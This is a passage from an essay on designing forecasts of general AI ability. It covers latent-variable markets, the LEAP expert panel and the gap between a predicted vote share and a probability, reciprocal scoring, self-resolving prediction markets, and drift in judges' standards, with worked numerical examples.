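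It is less clear what such a market would measure. A commenter asked what ties the latent variable to its title, and tailcalled replied that the market would work just as well without a title. Traders earn points for finding whatever makes the indicators rise and fall together. With AI, that might be general ability or developers training their models on similar tests.

The second possibility breaks the assumption that the indicators are independent at a given level of ability. Suppose that in the example, any low-ability system that does well enough to replace remote workers also does well at the new games, because the same training produces both results. A low-ability system then has a 0.1 chance of doing both, instead of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. After YES, NO, YES, the weight of "low" becomes 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.042, and the chance of "high" falls from 0.89 to 0.61. Epoch AI's index has the same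 weakness, because it also assumes that one underlying ability explains why models do well on many tests at once.

tailcalled's general advice, to use many indicators that cover different aspects of the subject, would help. A market on general ability could include some that developers can't easily train for, such as games written after the model was finished. It could also have a second latent variable for preparation, and tailcalled would like to allow several, but knows of no convenient way for people to bet on them.

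No platform appears to have adopted the idea. tailcalled discussed it with people at Metaculus and offered free guidance, code and up to $10,000 towards building it. The Manifold developer suggested starting with a self-contained software package and might have been willing to work on it at a hackathon. About two years after the proposal, tailcalled was less enthusiastic but still curious what would happen if anybody tried it.

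A reader can make a rough version of this estimate by hand from ordinary markets. Suppose three markets stand at 48%, 46% and 30%, and the reader accepts the probabilities in the table of indicators. Working back from the first market's price gives a probability of (0.48 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.4 for the capability, and the other two also give 0.4. If the market on remote jobs rose from 30% to 40% while the others did not change, its implied probability would rise to 0.6. The reader would then have to decide whether its traders had learned something about AI in general or only about employers.

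## Settling on the later judgement of other people

A latent-variable market leaves general ability undefined and pays traders on several indicators. Another way to keep the question broad is to pay forecasters according to how other people answer it. Those people may be a panel that votes years later, a second group of forecasters answering at the same time, or the last trader in a market.

### A vote in 2030

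The Forecasting Research Institute has been surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) roughly monthly since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 339 experts from AI research, industry, economics and policy. The institute puts many of the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

The first survey described three ways AI might look at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI writes good literature reviews but rarely solves difficult problems. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. The "moderate" scenario lies in between. Forecasters predicted what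 percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030.

An ability counts if any AI system has it, even if nobody uses the system. The computing must cost no more than a suitable professional would have earned for the same time in 2025, and the system should be about as reliable as professionals were that year. According to the results quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

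Two panelists who agree on every fact could still vote differently, because they will have to decide which parts of a scenario matter most. For example, AI agents' mathematical results in the summer of 2026 don't fit the "slow" scenario, but the agents' poor writing doesn't fit the "rapid" one.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the survey's "slow" scenario requires a lot of progress, and that offering it as the minimum may push forecasts up. One of the report's authors replied that the scenario is also the best match for any slower progress, and that some people thought AI had already reached it.

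### Why a share of votes is not a probability

The institute at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. The mistake is easy to see with figures adapted from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025). Suppose an expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The average share she expects is

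0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

The institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is 36%, although she believes the chance is 23%. If it used the absolute error, her best answer would be 20%. The formula that separates a YES ruling from the capability itself also applies here, with the panel's vote in place of the ruling. Another expert might also answer 36% because he is sure that progress will be mixed and the panel will split.

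The institute corrected its report, but the correction can't change the answers respondents gave. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably did too. The published average may therefore combine predicted votes with plain probabilities.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel because a stubborn expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict what his colleagues will say, and researchers can check that prediction. titotal found this reasonable but recommended asking separately for the expert's own probability of rapid progress and for the share of the panel that would agree if it happened. The second answer would be valuable because, with most other designs, readers have to guess how likely the question is to resolve YES if the capability exists.

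### When half the panel will call it AGI

In spring 2026 the institute asked when more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the human labor.

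According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance of such a majority before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Quoting 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leaves out the other 20%. Multiplying the medians is only a rough method, but it gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The definition is very demanding, because AI could meet it in every office job but one and still fall short.

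The same survey asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with the impact of earlier technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity as the technology of a century, and another 35% chance that it would rank higher. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and the public expected a smaller impact.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Few of today's experts will be alive to collect a prize in 2100. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains how to reward forecasters without that wait. Under reciprocal scoring, an organizer recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into groups that can't communicate, and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on, and the same argument supports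 voting by UMA's token holders.

Rewarding forecasters for matching one another can sustain careless answers as well as careful ones. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Any of these answers could last, because nobody can gain by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer survives if all the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the work, and all believe that careful work leads to a single answer. That belief is doubtful for AI, since Murphy and colleagues report that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts.

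To test the method, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including temperatures, oil prices and Covid cases, about four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The first group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, the second competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had its prizes awarded at random. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions and competed on the actual outcomes.

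The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the unscored group's mean. Lower is better.

| Group | People | Central forecast | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, scored against outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

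Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on central forecasts and slightly worse on the full range (p = 0.03), and both did better than no scoring. But the participants had two advantages that forecasters lack on questions about general ability. They had plenty of historical data, and the panel they were predicting was itself trying to match the facts.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two independent teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated US Covid deaths under 13 different policies, and each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but both were far too optimistic. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

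Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private information. Karger and colleagues answer that someone on a large opposing team will probably find the same information. If each of 50 members independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the team will miss it only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). This argument works for an obscure article but not for a company's unreleased model. An employee who knows the model is much better than outsiders think would score best by forecasting as if she didn't know.

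### A market that settles itself

The employee would have more reason to use what she knows if later forecasters could see her answer and learn from it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market around this idea:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds her own information and states a probability.
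2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small, fixed probability.
3. The last k traders receive a flat fee.
4. The market pays everyone before them according to how much they moved the forecast toward the final trader's.

If a trader changes the forecast from p to q and the final forecast is r, she receives

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

If a trader moved the forecast from p to q, an ordinary market of this kind would pay them ln(q/p) after a YES and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) after a NO. Here the final forecast counts as a partial YES. Traders could also buy contracts, and a YES contract would pay 80 cents if the final forecast was 80%.

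Suppose the market opens at 50%. Ada raises the forecast to 60%, Ben raises it to 75%, and many others follow. The table shows what Ada and Ben receive for two possible final forecasts.

| | Final forecast 80% | Final forecast 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, from 50% to 60% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Ben, from 60% to 75% | +0.08 | −0.26 |

Ada should report what she believes because she can't predict which way later information will move the forecast. If she believes 60%, she expects an honest final forecast to be 60% on average. Reporting 60% then earns her 0.02 on average, while reporting 80% would lose her 0.08.

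This reasoning fails if her claim can change the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a trader whose evidence implies 49%, but who could have had evidence implying 99%. If she reports 99% and the next trader knows almost nothing, he will believe her and also say about 99%. If he is the final trader, lying earns her 0.64 more than telling the truth.

The organizer can counter the lie by having enough people trade after Ada that their evidence outweighs it. Suppose each trader has one clue, and the organizer wants to guarantee that Ada's expectation of the final forecast stays within one percentage point of her real belief, whatever she reports. By the paper's formula, 45 later traders are enough if each clue points the right way 70% of the time, 149 if it does so 60% of the time, and 461 if it does so 55% of the time. Fewer may be enough in practice, but many markets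 on AGI have attracted only a few dozen people, and most of them probably have weak clues.

The proof rests on five assumptions:

- Traders are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about each other.
- They start from the same probabilities, and all of them know this.
- Different evidence leads a trader to a different forecast, so others can work out what she saw.
- Once the true answer is given, one trader's evidence reveals nothing more about another's.
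- Everyone's evidence has some minimum strength, and nobody's is overwhelming.

Under these assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Only the last assumption goes beyond the usual theory of prediction markets. There are other equilibria, such as everyone repeating the same number regardless of the evidence, but then traders after the first would earn nothing because they wouldn't improve on the previous forecast.

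### When everybody makes the same mistake

The assumption about independent evidence is the hardest to satisfy in a market on AI. Suppose five traders start at 50% and all rely on one benchmark result, which indicates the correct answer 70% of the time. The forecast should rise to 70% and stay there. If each trader mistakes the others' forecasts for separate evidence, the odds grow by a factor of 7/3 five times, and the forecast reaches 98.6%. These traders would lose money in an ordinary market whenever the answer turned out to be NO, but a self-resolving market would pay the early ones well because the final trader had made the same mistake.

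Skilled forecasters have shared errors about AI before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate and that both groups underestimated AI progress. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best model at the end of the year to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Forecasters who agree often give very different reasons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which is some comfort because it means they aren't all copying one argument.

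*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, is more skeptical. Researchers ran a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, and paid traders at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the review does not count this as evidence for self-resolving markets because the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results. It also calls a market that settles on its own price a bubble without a fundamental value.

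That criticism is fair for ordinary trading but too strong for the 2023 design, whose random close and flat fees give traders a reason to be honest. Real traders may not respond as the theory predicts, however. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that evidence may not be independent when it takes effort to gather, and they call experiments the most important next step. They say earlier tests of related methods had mixed results.

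The proof also assumes that the question has a true answer. "Does AGI exist?" may not have one until someone defines the term, and until then traders would be predicting how later traders will use it. The design suits a question that has a definite answer nobody has checked, such as whether any current model could clear Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours of play. Traders who had used the models for similar games would have evidence, and the market could pay them without anyone running the test.

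The organizer can also choose the final traders. Srinivasan and colleagues note that k trusted people could report last instead of closing the market at random. An expert panel could study the system before answering, which would make a shared mistake less likely, but traders would be predicting the panel's opinion.

### When the judges' standards change

A panel that votes years later has far more evidence than today's forecasters, but its members may interpret the question's terms differently. People get used to what AI can do and start to notice what it can't. Companies may also use "AGI" so loosely that experts begin to do the same.

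A small change in standards can reverse a majority vote. Suppose panelists rate AI on a common scale, and the scores they require for AGI are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the best system scores 105, 69% of panelists will say that AGI exists. If the mean requirement rises to 108 while the system stays the same, only 38% will. A contract that required a majority would then resolve NO instead of YES, and one that paid according to the share of votes would pay 38 cents on the dollar instead of 69.

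LEAP's definitions prevent some of this by using the performance of professionals in 2025 as the standard. But panelists in 2050 will have to remember or reconstruct how good an accountant was in 2025, and by then most accountants may have worked with AI for decades. Many panelists will also be new to the panel. The remark that AI had already reached the "slow" scenario shows that even people reading the same text at the same time can apply different standards.

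An organizer could measure the change by keeping detailed records of one system's work and having each new panel judge them. In the example, suppose the recorded system was at 95. It would get 31% of the first panel's votes but only 10% of the later panel's, which implies that the requirement had risen by eight points. Subtracting those eight points from the requirement would bring the newer system's share back up from 38% to 69%. The later judges would need records of failures as well as successes, and they shouldn't know which year's system they are judging.
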